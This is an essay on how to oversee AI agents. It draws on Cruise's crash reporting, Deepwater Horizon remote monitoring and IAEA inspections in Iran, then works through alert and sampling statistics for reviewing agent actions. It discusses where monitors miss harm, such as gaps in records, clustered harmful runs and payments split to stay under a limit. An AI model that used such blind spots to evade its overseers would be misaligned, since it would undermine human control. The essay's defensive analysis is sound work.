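NHTSA requires a written report within a day of a serious crash, with updates after 10 and 30 days, and the narrative must cover what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave the task of writing these reports mainly to a paralegal. He didn't know that the car had dragged a pedestrian when he wrote the first report, and the two lawyers and the communications director he asked to approve it didn't add that fact.

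For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates of any kind, checked the incident database, and filed a report stating that nothing had changed. By then NHTSA had had the full video for a week. The 30-day report did mention the dragging, after GM became involved.

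Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but it interviewed none of the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission makes it harder to accept that Cruise did not intend to mislead regulators in its written reports, though it may not have intended to mislead them on the video calls.

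Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement. It had already paid $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reporting and $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case. Losing its permit cost Cruise far more. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October 2023, partly because the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency, and Cruise never again carried passengers in California without a human driver.

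### What vehicle recorders must store

A standard recorder could have given the regulators a short list of events that didn't depend on a video call. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars with a person in the driver's seat, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, along with detected collisions and severe faults. Each entry includes the date, time and, where relevant, the reason. A separate UN rule on event data recorders covers physical data about a crash, such as the car's speed and braking in the five seconds before impact.

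The US doesn't apply these rules, and neither recorder has to store video. Even so, a list showing a collision followed by a minimum-risk manoeuvre wouldn't have revealed that someone was under the car, but it would have given NHTSA an obvious reason to ask where the car went after the impact.

German law goes further for cars that drive themselves without anyone on board. The keeper of the car must store its position and speed, its software version, the commands it receives from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of its connection. The keeper must store this data when remote staff intervene, and after accidents, near misses and malfunctions. If a remote assistant gives bad advice, an investigator can check whether the connection was slow at the time. Few logs of AI agents include anything similar, although it would be easy to record how long an approval request took to reach the approver.

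### Rules for remote staff

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's current rules on 28 April. Remote drivers need a permit, a suitable licence held for at least three years, and a nearly clean driving record. Remote assistants need a valid licence and training for each type of request they handle. The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't prove that someone knows American road rules. The concern is reasonable, but training and testing on those rules would address it more directly than a ban on overseas staff.

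The rules set no ratio of staff to cars, but companies must explain how they decide how many assistants to have available. Since 1 July, staff who know the car's situation have had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. Under this rule, the 53-minute hold during the power cut would have been a clear breach, whatever the average waiting time that night.

Germany treats remote driving separately from autonomous driving. Its ordinance on remote driving came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. It allows a person in a control centre to drive a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and a Berlin car-sharing service plans to deliver rental cars this way, as heise online reported in *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*. Soliton Systems, a supplier of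 video equipment, gives the maximum video delay as 200 ms in *Teleoperation Takes the Wheel*. If that is right, a car at 50 km/h would travel up to 2.8 metres before the camera's image reached the driver.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys that have no responsible person on board. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised that companies should need permission to drive a car remotely from beyond line of sight, and that nobody should do so from abroad.

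The Act also makes it a criminal offence to withhold safety information from regulators or to give them false or misleading safety information. Under a law like this, a company in Cruise's position would take a serious risk if it showed regulators a video without also telling them what happened in it.

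## Sensors and authority on site: remote monitoring of offshore drilling

Unlike a driverless car, an offshore drilling rig has a crew on board who can look at the equipment and act on what they see. The oil company may also send some of the rig's live sensor readings to engineers on shore, which the industry calls remote real-time monitoring. The Deepwater Horizon had such a link on 20 April 2010, when its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and eleven workers died. Signs of trouble reached shore 48 minutes before the explosion, but nobody there seems to have been watching for them.

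### What reached the shore

Drillers pump a heavy fluid, called mud, down the inside of the drill pipe, and it flows back up around the outside. The mud's weight keeps oil and gas out of the well. If the mud is too light, oil and gas can flow in. Drillers call this a kick, and it can become a blowout if nobody stops it.

During a kick, more fluid comes out of the well than the pumps send in, and the tanks that collect it fill faster than expected. The pressure in the drill pipe may also change for no obvious reason. With the pumps off, someone can walk over and see whether fluid is still flowing. If it is, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well.

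The Deepwater Horizon rig had two monitoring systems, according to a 2011 report by the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential inquiry. Transocean, which owned the rig, used Hitec. BP, which was in charge of the well, hired a contractor to run Sperry-Sun, the only one of the two that sent data to shore.

| Information | On the rig | On shore |
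|---|---|---|
| Drill pipe pressure, tank volumes and flow into the well | Yes | Yes |
| Sperry-Sun readings of flow out and gas | Until 9:10 p.m. | Until 9:10 p.m. |
| Hitec reading of flow out | Yes | No |
| Live video | Yes | No |
| A direct look at the returning fluid | Yes | No |

BP staff in Houston, BP's two partners in the well and the contractor's own offices could all view the data. They apparently used it to study the geology, support customers and check data quality. Transocean, whose crew ran the rig, received none of it on shore.

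### The last hour on the Deepwater Horizon

That evening the crew was replacing mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which is lighter. The cement at the bottom had failed to seal the well, so oil and gas began to enter at about 8:50 p.m. At 8:52, BP's site leader rang a senior engineer on shore, who had the data on his screen, to ask about a later test. They don't appear to have discussed how other work on the rig was affecting the readings. The engineer probably couldn't have spotted the inflow then, because the first signs appeared at around 9 p.m.

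At 9:01 the drill pipe pressure started to rise when it should have been falling. It had risen about 100 pounds per square inch (psi) by 9:08, and it rose another 250 psi over the next six minutes while the pumps were off. The crew missed both increases. At about 9:30 they noticed a different pressure problem and spent roughly ten minutes investigating it. They didn't start to close the blowout preventer until 9:41, when mud was already pouring onto the rig. The first explosion came at 9:49.

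The flow readings were harder to interpret. At 8:59 the crew slowed the pumps and also began emptying a small tank into the pipe that carried fluid back from the well. From then on, the flow meter showed a sum:

reading = flow from the pumps + flow from the tank + extra flow from the kick

Suppose, with invented figures, that the pumps were sending in 800 gallons a minute and the meter read 1,000. The extra 200 could all have come from the tank, or 150 from the tank and 50 from a kick. An engineer on shore who hadn't heard about the tank might have raised a false alarm, while one who had might have mistaken a real kick for flow from the tank. The contractor's employee assigned to watch these readings on the rig attributed every odd flow reading in this period to the tank.

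At about 9:10 the crew began sending the returning fluid overboard, which bypassed the Sperry-Sun flow meter and the gas sensors. People on shore therefore had no measurement of the flow out of the well for the last 39 minutes. The Hitec meter was further upstream and could still have measured it, but its data were lost when the rig sank. The link to shore did not prevent the accident, but it preserved the Sperry-Sun log, which is the only data set that survived and the source of much of what investigators know.

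The chief counsel thought the pressure changes should have worried anyone who saw them. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, a working paper for the US Chemical Safety Board, is more forgiving. He cites an analyst who told investigators that the data did not clearly show a kick and that he might have acted no differently. The analyst could interpret the log only after a long briefing from the man who had been on duty. Hopkins concludes that live data are of little help to people on shore unless they often speak to the rig by phone. The analyst's testimony is a useful check on hindsight, but an engineer in Houston didn't need to be sure there was a kick to call the rig and ask why the pressure was rising with the pumps off.

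The people who watched the data on the rig could alert the drillers but did not control the equipment, and they had little influence over work that disrupted the data. That afternoon the crew had pumped mud straight to a supply ship for almost four hours, bypassing the tanks that help reveal a kick. The contractor's employee on that shift objected at a meeting, and her colleagues dismissed her concern. They promised to tell her when the transfer had finished, but never did.

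### The 2016 assessment

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates drilling in US federal waters, asked the National Academies in July 2014 how it should use remote monitoring. The Transportation Research Board published the resulting study, *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, in 2016. BSEE wanted to know which operations and readings companies should monitor, what automation could contribute, and how monitoring could help maintain equipment. It also asked whether to write monitoring into its rules and how to use it in enforcement.

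A National Academies committee of ten people from industry and universities met six times over a year. It held a two-day workshop in Houston in April 2015 and visited monitoring centres belonging to BP, Chevron, Shell, Anadarko and Schlumberger. The committee reported that monitoring practice varied widely and followed no common standard. Some companies monitored only certain wells, depending on the risk.

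Operators told the committee that remote monitoring made drilling safer, cut delays and reduced damage to equipment. The findings include no accident figures to support this. Most speakers came from oil companies, drilling contractors and their suppliers, who had first-hand experience but also an interest in avoiding strict rules. BSEE paid for the study, but the funding doesn't seem to have decided the outcome, since the committee judged many ideas in BSEE's 2014 internal report unachievable.

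One of those ideas was a monitoring centre run by the regulator for the whole Gulf of Mexico. The committee thought such a centre was not warranted and would not be effective at the time, and it cited staffing, legal and technical obstacles to BSEE's plans. The Deepwater Horizon gives another reason for doubt. Its readings were hard to interpret without knowing what else the crew was doing, and a civil servant watching dozens of rigs could hardly stay in regular contact with every crew.

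The committee also did not expect remote data to reduce the number of inspection visits, which the regulations required anyway. Past data could help inspectors decide where to go and what to examine. Companies said they would welcome inspectors at their monitoring centres, but not as a replacement for visits to the rigs.

### Sensors that check each other

Companies at the workshop doubted the validity and reliability of their sensor data, and expected extra sensors to make the problem worse because someone would have to maintain them. The Deepwater Horizon's flow meters, for example, estimated the flow indirectly. One was a paddle that the fluid pushed upwards, and the other used sound to measure the fluid's depth. A crane moving on deck could tilt the rig enough to disturb the readings.

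The committee replied that a well-designed network of sensors could check itself. Two sensors that disagree reveal a fault, and a third can usually show which of them is wrong. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. If software accepts whatever at least two of them agree on, the result is wrong at most

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12% of the time. But if the rig's swaying throws off all three together 1% of the time, the error rate can't fall below 1%, however well the sensors work otherwise.

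It also matters whether two readings come from different sensors. The Hitec and Sperry-Sun screens looked different, but both showed drill pipe pressure from the same Hitec sensor. If that sensor had failed, the two screens would still have agreed. A firm that oversees an AI agent has the same problem if its dashboard and its auditor's dashboard both use data from the harness's log.

The presidential commission wanted software to do some of this checking and objected to depending on "the right person to be looking at the right data at the right time". Hopkins doubted that software could do this with the existing instruments, because their readings made sense only to someone who knew what else the crew was doing. Both points seem right. An alarm for rising pressure would have been useful at 9:08, but the software would also have needed data on which valves were open to distinguish a kick from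 an emptying tank.

### Who decides, and when to call

Industry representatives at the workshop all believed that decisions should stay with the people on the rig. The National Academies agreed that awareness of the situation on board is important and that remote data don't always provide the context. The last hour on the Deepwater Horizon supports this view but also shows that people on site can misread what they see.

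If the crew on the rig makes the final decisions, staff on shore need clear rules on when to raise concerns. The committee called for written procedures covering how either side starts a discussion and what happens when someone on shore sees an anomaly. Companies with monitoring centres already had procedures, but these differed between companies. BSEE's internal report had recommended that the rules specify who talks to whom, and how staff identify, verify and escalate a concern.

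For example, a rule might require shore staff to ring the driller if the pressure rises by 100 psi without explanation while the pumps run steadily. If the driller couldn't explain the rise within five minutes, the crew would have to stop the pumps and check for flow. On 20 April this rule would have prompted a call at 9:08 and a check by 9:13. According to the chief counsel, oil and gas had not passed the blowout preventer at about 9:30, so closing it soon after the check should have controlled the well.

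The rule would also have to define what counts as a check. When the pumps stopped at 9:08, the contractor's employee looked at the video of the return pipe and reported no flow, although the flow meter showed fluid still coming out. The fluid may already have been going overboard at a point outside the camera's view. Someone needed to go and look at the pipe upstream of that point, and apparently nobody did.

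### A minimum data set and monitoring matched to risk

The committee recommended that BSEE and the industry agree on a minimum set of data to monitor and store, to which companies could add whatever a particular well required. It declined to write a single list of readings for every operation because wells, rigs and technology differ too much. This compromise is sensible, but it left the hardest choices to a technical committee at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body.

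The committee also wanted monitoring to depend on risk. A company would assess each well, explain its plans when it applied for a drilling permit, and monitor where the safety benefit justified the cost. BSEE could challenge a plan it thought inadequate and later check whether the company was following it. The committee did not support compulsory continuous monitoring of every well. A remote link to shore may also give an attacker a way in, since many older control systems on rigs were not designed for outside connections.

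### The US monitoring rule

BSEE published its new well control rules, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), just as the committee was finishing. The monitoring duty took effect three years later, on 29 April 2019, according to BSEE's *Real-Time Monitoring (RTM)*. Just over two weeks later, the Trump administration issued a revised version of the rules. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, still had the 2019 wording of the monitoring section.

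The section applies to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed or on a floating facility, and to wells with very high pressure and temperature. Companies must use an independent, automatic and continuous system to gather data on the blowout preventer's controls, the circulating fluid and, where there are suitable tools, conditions at the bottom of the well. They must transmit the data as they gather it, unless an unforeseeable or unpreventable interruption stops them.

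Each company writes its own monitoring plan. The plan has to cover the types of data, how the company will transmit, label and store them, the qualifications of the people who monitor them, and how those people communicate with the rig. It also has to set out what the company will do if it loses the data or the connection, and when it will tell BSEE. BSEE can see the plan and the data on request but doesn't receive a live feed.

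This largely follows the committee's advice, although BSEE wrote the first draft before the committee reported. The 2015 proposal, which the National Academies reprinted, would have required systems able to record and transmit "all aspects" of the equipment. The current text asks only for data "regarding" it, so companies have more choice over what to include. The section doesn't require the monitoring staff to be on shore, and it gives them no power to stop work. It also doesn't require a flow meter to stay in use when the crew reroutes the fluid. The lack of such readings was the main gap in the data from the Deepwater Horizon.

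Most later changes have concerned other matters. BSEE revised the well-control rules again in 2023, and Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* describes a February 2026 proposal to relax some of them, for instance by giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. BSEE has also proposed changing the monitoring requirements in a separate rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

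### Progress by 2023

Thirteen years after the blowout, the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) rated the industry's handling of equipment and design, including remote monitoring, between "concerning" and "neutral". This was a significant improvement on a decade earlier, and some companies did much better. The industry had an excellent record of developing technology for efficiency, but it had not taken full advantage of monitoring, automation and operating data to improve safety.

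These ratings rest on expert judgement. The available figures on loss of well control fluctuated too much to show a trend, so they can't establish whether remote monitoring has prevented any blowouts. Richard Sears of Stanford University chaired both studies, so the second is not fully independent of the first. Its funding came from a different source, legal settlements over the Deepwater Horizon, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023).

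The 2023 study also found that contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, while BSEE's direct authority covers only the companies that hire them. A regulator of AI agents could have a similar gap in its authority if it could regulate the manufacturer in Leeds but not the supplier of the harness.

### Applying this to AI agents

The need for context applies to AI systems in almost the same way. Suppose the gateway in Leeds is down for repairs and someone sends a batch of payments through the bank's website. The staff in Bristol would see fewer payments than usual and might assume it was a quiet afternoon. Anyone who plans to bypass a monitored route should therefore tell the overseers first and wait until they have another way to see the payments. Bristol also needs a named person whose job is to watch for harmful payments, since using the feed only for monthly reports would repeat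 BP's mistake.

AI oversight can also adopt the offshore practices of matching monitoring to risk and requiring a minimum data set, with additions for each use. An agent that edits software and one that pays suppliers need the same core fields, plus records specific to their tasks.

Doubts about sensors apply only partly to payment monitoring. A log that records a payment of £8,400 doesn't drift or need calibrating, unlike a paddle that measures flow in a pipe. Software that estimates how suspicious a payment looks does have an error rate, as a rig's flow meter does. That rate may change when the firm installs a new model, so the firm should retest the software after each update.

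The case for leaving decisions on site depends heavily on having a crew there. A driller can look at the returning fluid and close the well, but nobody in Leeds can watch the agent in the same way. The 2016 committee made an exception for platforms with no crew, where the decision-makers sit at the nearest staffed facility with a connection. An AI agent is more like one of those platforms, so the staff in Bristol should be able to stop a payment without persuading someone in Leeds.

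People in Leeds still know things that people in Bristol don't, so it would be reasonable to let either office stop a payment but require both to agree before releasing it. A false alarm would then delay an invoice by about an hour, which costs far less than shutting down a rig.

The value of inspection visits also depends on what an inspector can see there. On a rig, an inspector can find a corroded valve that no sensor covers, but an inspector in Leeds would do better to make a small test payment by every route and check which payments appear on the screens in Bristol.

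## Gaps in the record: nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors combine visits with remote monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, sends people to measure the material and leaves instruments to show whether anyone has moved it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Surveillance Laboratory* (2015), inspectors cover around 700 facilities a year, far too many to keep a person at each. The instruments are in buildings run by the inspected party, which may have something to hide.

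### Cameras, seals and detectors

IAEA cameras take still pictures, which saves battery power and makes the results easier to review than film. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, and inspectors check them against the plant's normal and reported operations (IAEA, 2016). The time between pictures depends on how quickly someone could move the material. Gabor Hadfi, then head of the IAEA's surveillance team, gave the example of a store where moving anything requires a crane. If the job takes half an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will capture it about three times. A camera that takes one picture an hour would miss half of these jobs. An AI agent can request a payment in under a second, so its log has to record every event.

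A camera also can't show whether a container is full or empty, so the IAEA installs unattended detectors that measure neutrons and gamma rays, along with sensors for temperature and flow.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container, though it doesn't keep anyone out. One type is a loop of fibre-optic cable. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which leaves a unique pattern when light shines through. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new picture on the next visit. The IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year. It also has an electronic type that sends light pulses round the loop and records the date, time and length of each opening, so a reviewer can go straight to the camera's pictures from those minutes.

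The instruments need protection too, so they usually sit in tamper-indicating enclosures, which nobody can open without leaving a trace. A camera can sign each picture inside its enclosure, so that staff at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna can detect later changes. If a computer elsewhere in the plant signed the pictures, the operator could give it false ones. But even a properly signed picture could show a photograph that someone had put in front of the lens.

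### When one device fails

A second device of a different kind makes such tricks harder. Suppose a storeroom's only door has an electronic seal on it and a camera facing it. If the lights fail, the camera's pictures are black, but the seal's record can still show that the door stayed shut. If someone breaks the seal, the pictures may show who it was and what they carried out. To remove a container in secret, someone would have to defeat both devices at the same time.

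The two devices can still fail at the same time. If they share the plant's power supply and it fails for 20 hours a year, the room goes unmonitored for at least those 20 hours, so each device needs its own backup battery.

Like the heartbeats from an agent's harness, status messages show the staff in Vienna that a camera is still working. They can also report its battery level, its remaining storage and whether its case is closed.

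### A late record and a lost one

When data stop arriving, the cause may be a broken link or a broken camera. If only the link is broken, the camera can keep recording and the IAEA can collect its pictures later, but if the camera is broken, there are no pictures to collect.

In March 2022, after Russian forces had taken over the Chornobyl site and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the IAEA announced that it had stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems at both. Transmission later resumed, but the link to Zaporizhzhia failed again that summer. Such an interruption needn't leave a permanent gap in the record. If the cameras keep recording and nobody tampers with them, reviewers can later reconstruct what they would have seen live. But if someone removed material on the first day of a two-week outage, the IAEA would find out at least two weeks late.

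Inspectors still have to be able to reach equipment that stores its data locally. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports to the agency's board, describes the standard practice of servicing equipment at least every three months if it doesn't regularly send data to Vienna.

### Continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. The European safeguards research association ESARDA (2021) lists maintaining this record as one purpose of seals and cameras, because it reduces the need to measure material again.

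Suppose inspectors weigh 20 cylinders of uranium on 1 March, seal them and leave a camera running. If the seals are intact on 1 June and the pictures show no movement, the inspectors can still rely on the March weights. If the seals are broken and the camera failed in April, someone could have swapped a cylinder. A new camera installed on 1 June would record only what happened from then on, so the inspectors would have to weigh the cylinders and test their contents again to establish a new baseline.

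A new baseline can recover part of the history. If all the uranium is still there, nobody has diverted it, although someone might have borrowed a cylinder and returned it. Production is harder to recover. Suppose a workshop had 200 centrifuge rotors before the gap and has since used 50. It now has 250 and declares that it made 100, which fits:

200 + 100 − 50 = 250

If the workshop had made 130 and hidden 30, inspectors would still count 250. They could check its purchases of raw materials for evidence of the hidden 30, but they would have to rely on the workshop's own records or find a supplier's.

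### Iran's withheld recordings

Iran's centrifuge workshops presented this problem on a larger scale. Centrifuges enrich uranium. A 2015 nuclear agreement let the IAEA monitor how Iran made them, which Iran's safeguards agreement did not require. The US left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance a year later. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped the additional monitoring.

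Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a temporary compromise in which the instruments would keep recording but the recordings would stay in Iran. The IAEA hoped to recover them if the 2015 agreement came back into force. Iran's acting ambassador confirmed in Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* that the IAEA would get none of the recordings until Iran had returned to full compliance with the agreement.

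An AI company worried about its trade secrets might propose a similar arrangement. This is better than switching the cameras off, but it doesn't alert inspectors to a violation as it happens. For more than 15 months, the cameras could have recorded Iran hiding centrifuge parts without anyone at the IAEA knowing. The recordings could also have been damaged or lost while they were stored on site.

On 23 June 2021, an incident damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran then removed the IAEA's four cameras and showed them to inspectors in September. One camera had been destroyed and another badly damaged. Inspectors recovered storage media from the other three, but the destroyed camera's storage and recording unit were missing. The incident might have destroyed them, or someone might have taken them, and the IAEA asked Iran to explain their absence.

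Inspectors returned to Karaj on 26 September to install new cameras, but Iran refused them access (IAEA, 2021). Iran let them install the cameras in December. According to the IAEA's report of 9 June 2022, the agency could not rule out production at the workshop in between. By then, the IAEA could no longer fully restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's rotor production, but it could still have checked Iran's declarations against the surviving recordings.

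That June, Iran asked the IAEA to take down the remaining equipment covered by the 2015 agreement. Inspectors removed 27 cameras and two other monitors between 9 and 11 June and stored them in Iran under IAEA seals. The seals could reveal tampering with the recordings, but Iran could still withhold them. At first the IAEA thought it might cope with a short gap, but it was less hopeful in each of its reports of September 2022, November 2022 and September 2025.

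| Date | Time without the equipment | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Removal under way | Existing data might still be enough if the gap lasts no more than three to four weeks |
| September 2022 | 12 weeks | Extra inspections and all of Iran's records needed, with considerable difficulties even then |
| November 2022 | Five months | A new baseline would take a long time and remain uncertain |
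| September 2025 | Over three years | Continuity of knowledge about centrifuges can't be restored |

The IAEA didn't explain how it arrived at three to four weeks, but a short gap limits what anyone could have done. A hypothetical workshop that can make ten rotors a day could make up to 280 in four weeks and nearly 11,000 in three years. Resuming monitoring would stop the number of possible unrecorded rotors from growing, but wouldn't reduce it.

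### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA kept much better track of Iran's uranium than of its centrifuges, because inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly. The visits ended when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the US joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

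The last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, according to the IAEA report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026). The remaining 8 kg is an estimate.

Inspectors could in principle weigh the uranium again and compare it with these figures. This is presumably why the September 2025 report described only the loss of information about centrifuges and a few other items as permanent. But bombing makes the comparison harder, because if inspectors found 400 kg of the 60% material, the other 40 kg might be under rubble or hidden elsewhere.

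For now, the IAEA depends largely on commercial satellite images. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the attacks began.

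Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran ended that agreement in November. The US and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June 2026, the IAEA could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enrichment. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since the new attacks.

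The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 describes much the same position. The agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, correctly pointed out that this doesn't prove diversion. The claim that Iran has diverted nothing is "undecidable", in the terms Zhao uses for audits of AI agents.

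Iran's motive is also hard to infer from the gap. Iran blames the attacks and continuing American threats for the lack of inspections. The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but insists that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran has a real security concern, since inspection data could help an attacker choose targets. But it was already withholding recordings in 2021, long before the attacks.

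In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board didn't wait for proof that Iran had diverted nuclear material. An AI regulator could likewise treat a missing record as a breach in its own right. Otherwise a company that had done something forbidden might be better off losing the record than producing it.

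### An IAEA for AI

Proposals for international agreements on AI often use the IAEA as a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the agency's two verification tasks, checking that a country's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. It also notes that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new physical inventory, although this is slow and expensive.

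It isn't clear what an inspector would count in an AI inventory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's strength rests on physical measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

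Both papers are right about capabilities, but inspectors can check some things about software more precisely than they can weigh uranium. Suppose they record a hash of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then lose access to the site for a month. If the hash still matches when they return, the file is the same to the last bit, but they can't tell whether anyone copied it. Stealing uranium reduces the amount left at the site, whereas copying a model leaves the original file unchanged. No measurement of that file would reveal the copy, which might by then be running in another country.

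The chips that run AI models are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. A chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing could have been done during a gap in the record, though it can't show what the chips were used for. A data centre with 10,000 chips can provide at most 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If training a forbidden model takes 50 million, nobody could have trained it there from start to finish in that time. But someone could have finished a training run begun elsewhere, or used the chips to run a copied model.

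Insiders may know about a secret copy that no instrument could detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adopts features of the IAEA's system that encourage insiders to report violations, because satellites and other remote sensing probably won't detect every dangerous one. This could reveal a secret copy, but only if someone who knew about it was willing to risk reporting it.

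An AI inspectorate would also depend on consent, as the IAEA does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the agency's most intrusive inspections depend on a voluntary agreement, so the countries that cause the most concern can refuse them. A company that hires out an AI agent is easier to hold to its obligations, because its customers can make access to the records a condition of the contract. They should also have the records sent to them continuously, since they can't use a contract to recover data that the company has already lost.

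## How much a remote reviewer can catch

Even if the records are complete and reach Bristol on time, someone still has to notice the harmful actions in them. This is difficult when an agent takes thousands of actions a day and almost all of them are harmless.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a large company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Monitoring software flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others, so each day it raises

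10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the day's alerts take about 50 hours, a full day's work for seven people.

Software that caught all 10 harmful actions would hardly help, because it would find only one more a day and the reviewers would still have 1,000 false alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 9 true alerts among about 100 false ones, few enough for two people to check properly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when choosing such software, because a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of these actions correctly.

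People who guard company networks already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security centres experience burnout. One remedy is to run a check that needs little computation on everything and a more demanding one on whatever the first check flags. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra computation needed for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. In the example above, a second check that kept 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones would leave reviewers with about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones, but they would miss roughly one more harmful action a day.

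### What random sampling can find

Reviewers can also check actions at random, whether or not the software flagged them. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful and a reviewer checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who checks 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one harmful action, and one who checks 3,000 has a 95% chance. If only 10 in 100,000 are harmful, checking 1,000 gives about a 10% chance, and reaching 95% takes more than 25,000 checks.

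The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. If they recognise only 60% of them, and 0.1% of actions are harmful, the chance of catching at least one in 1,000 checks falls from 63% to 45%, and it takes about 5,000 checks to reach 95%.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent goes wrong, and it can turn up kinds of harm that nobody wrote an alert for. If reviewers check 3,000 random actions, find no harm and miss nothing, the firm can be about 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below 0.1%. At 100,000 actions a day, that could still mean almost 100 harmful actions daily.

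Checking a random sample of actions is the wrong method for stopping harm. A reviewer who checks 1% of actions will see about 1% of the harmful ones, and the rest will go through. If a single payment could ruin the firm, someone should check every payment of that size.

Sampling can also fail when harmful actions occur together. Suppose the agents' 100,000 actions come from 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, and every action in one run is harmful. A reviewer who picks 1,000 separate actions has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. A reviewer who reads 10 whole runs also checks 1,000 actions but has only a 1% chance of picking the harmful run.

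Reading whole runs can reveal harm that is visible only across several actions. Three payments of £4,900 to the same new account may each look ordinary, but together they could be an attempt to stay under a £5,000 limit. The firm could sample single actions to estimate error rates, and use alerts that add up related payments to find such patterns.

### Tired reviewers and trusted machines

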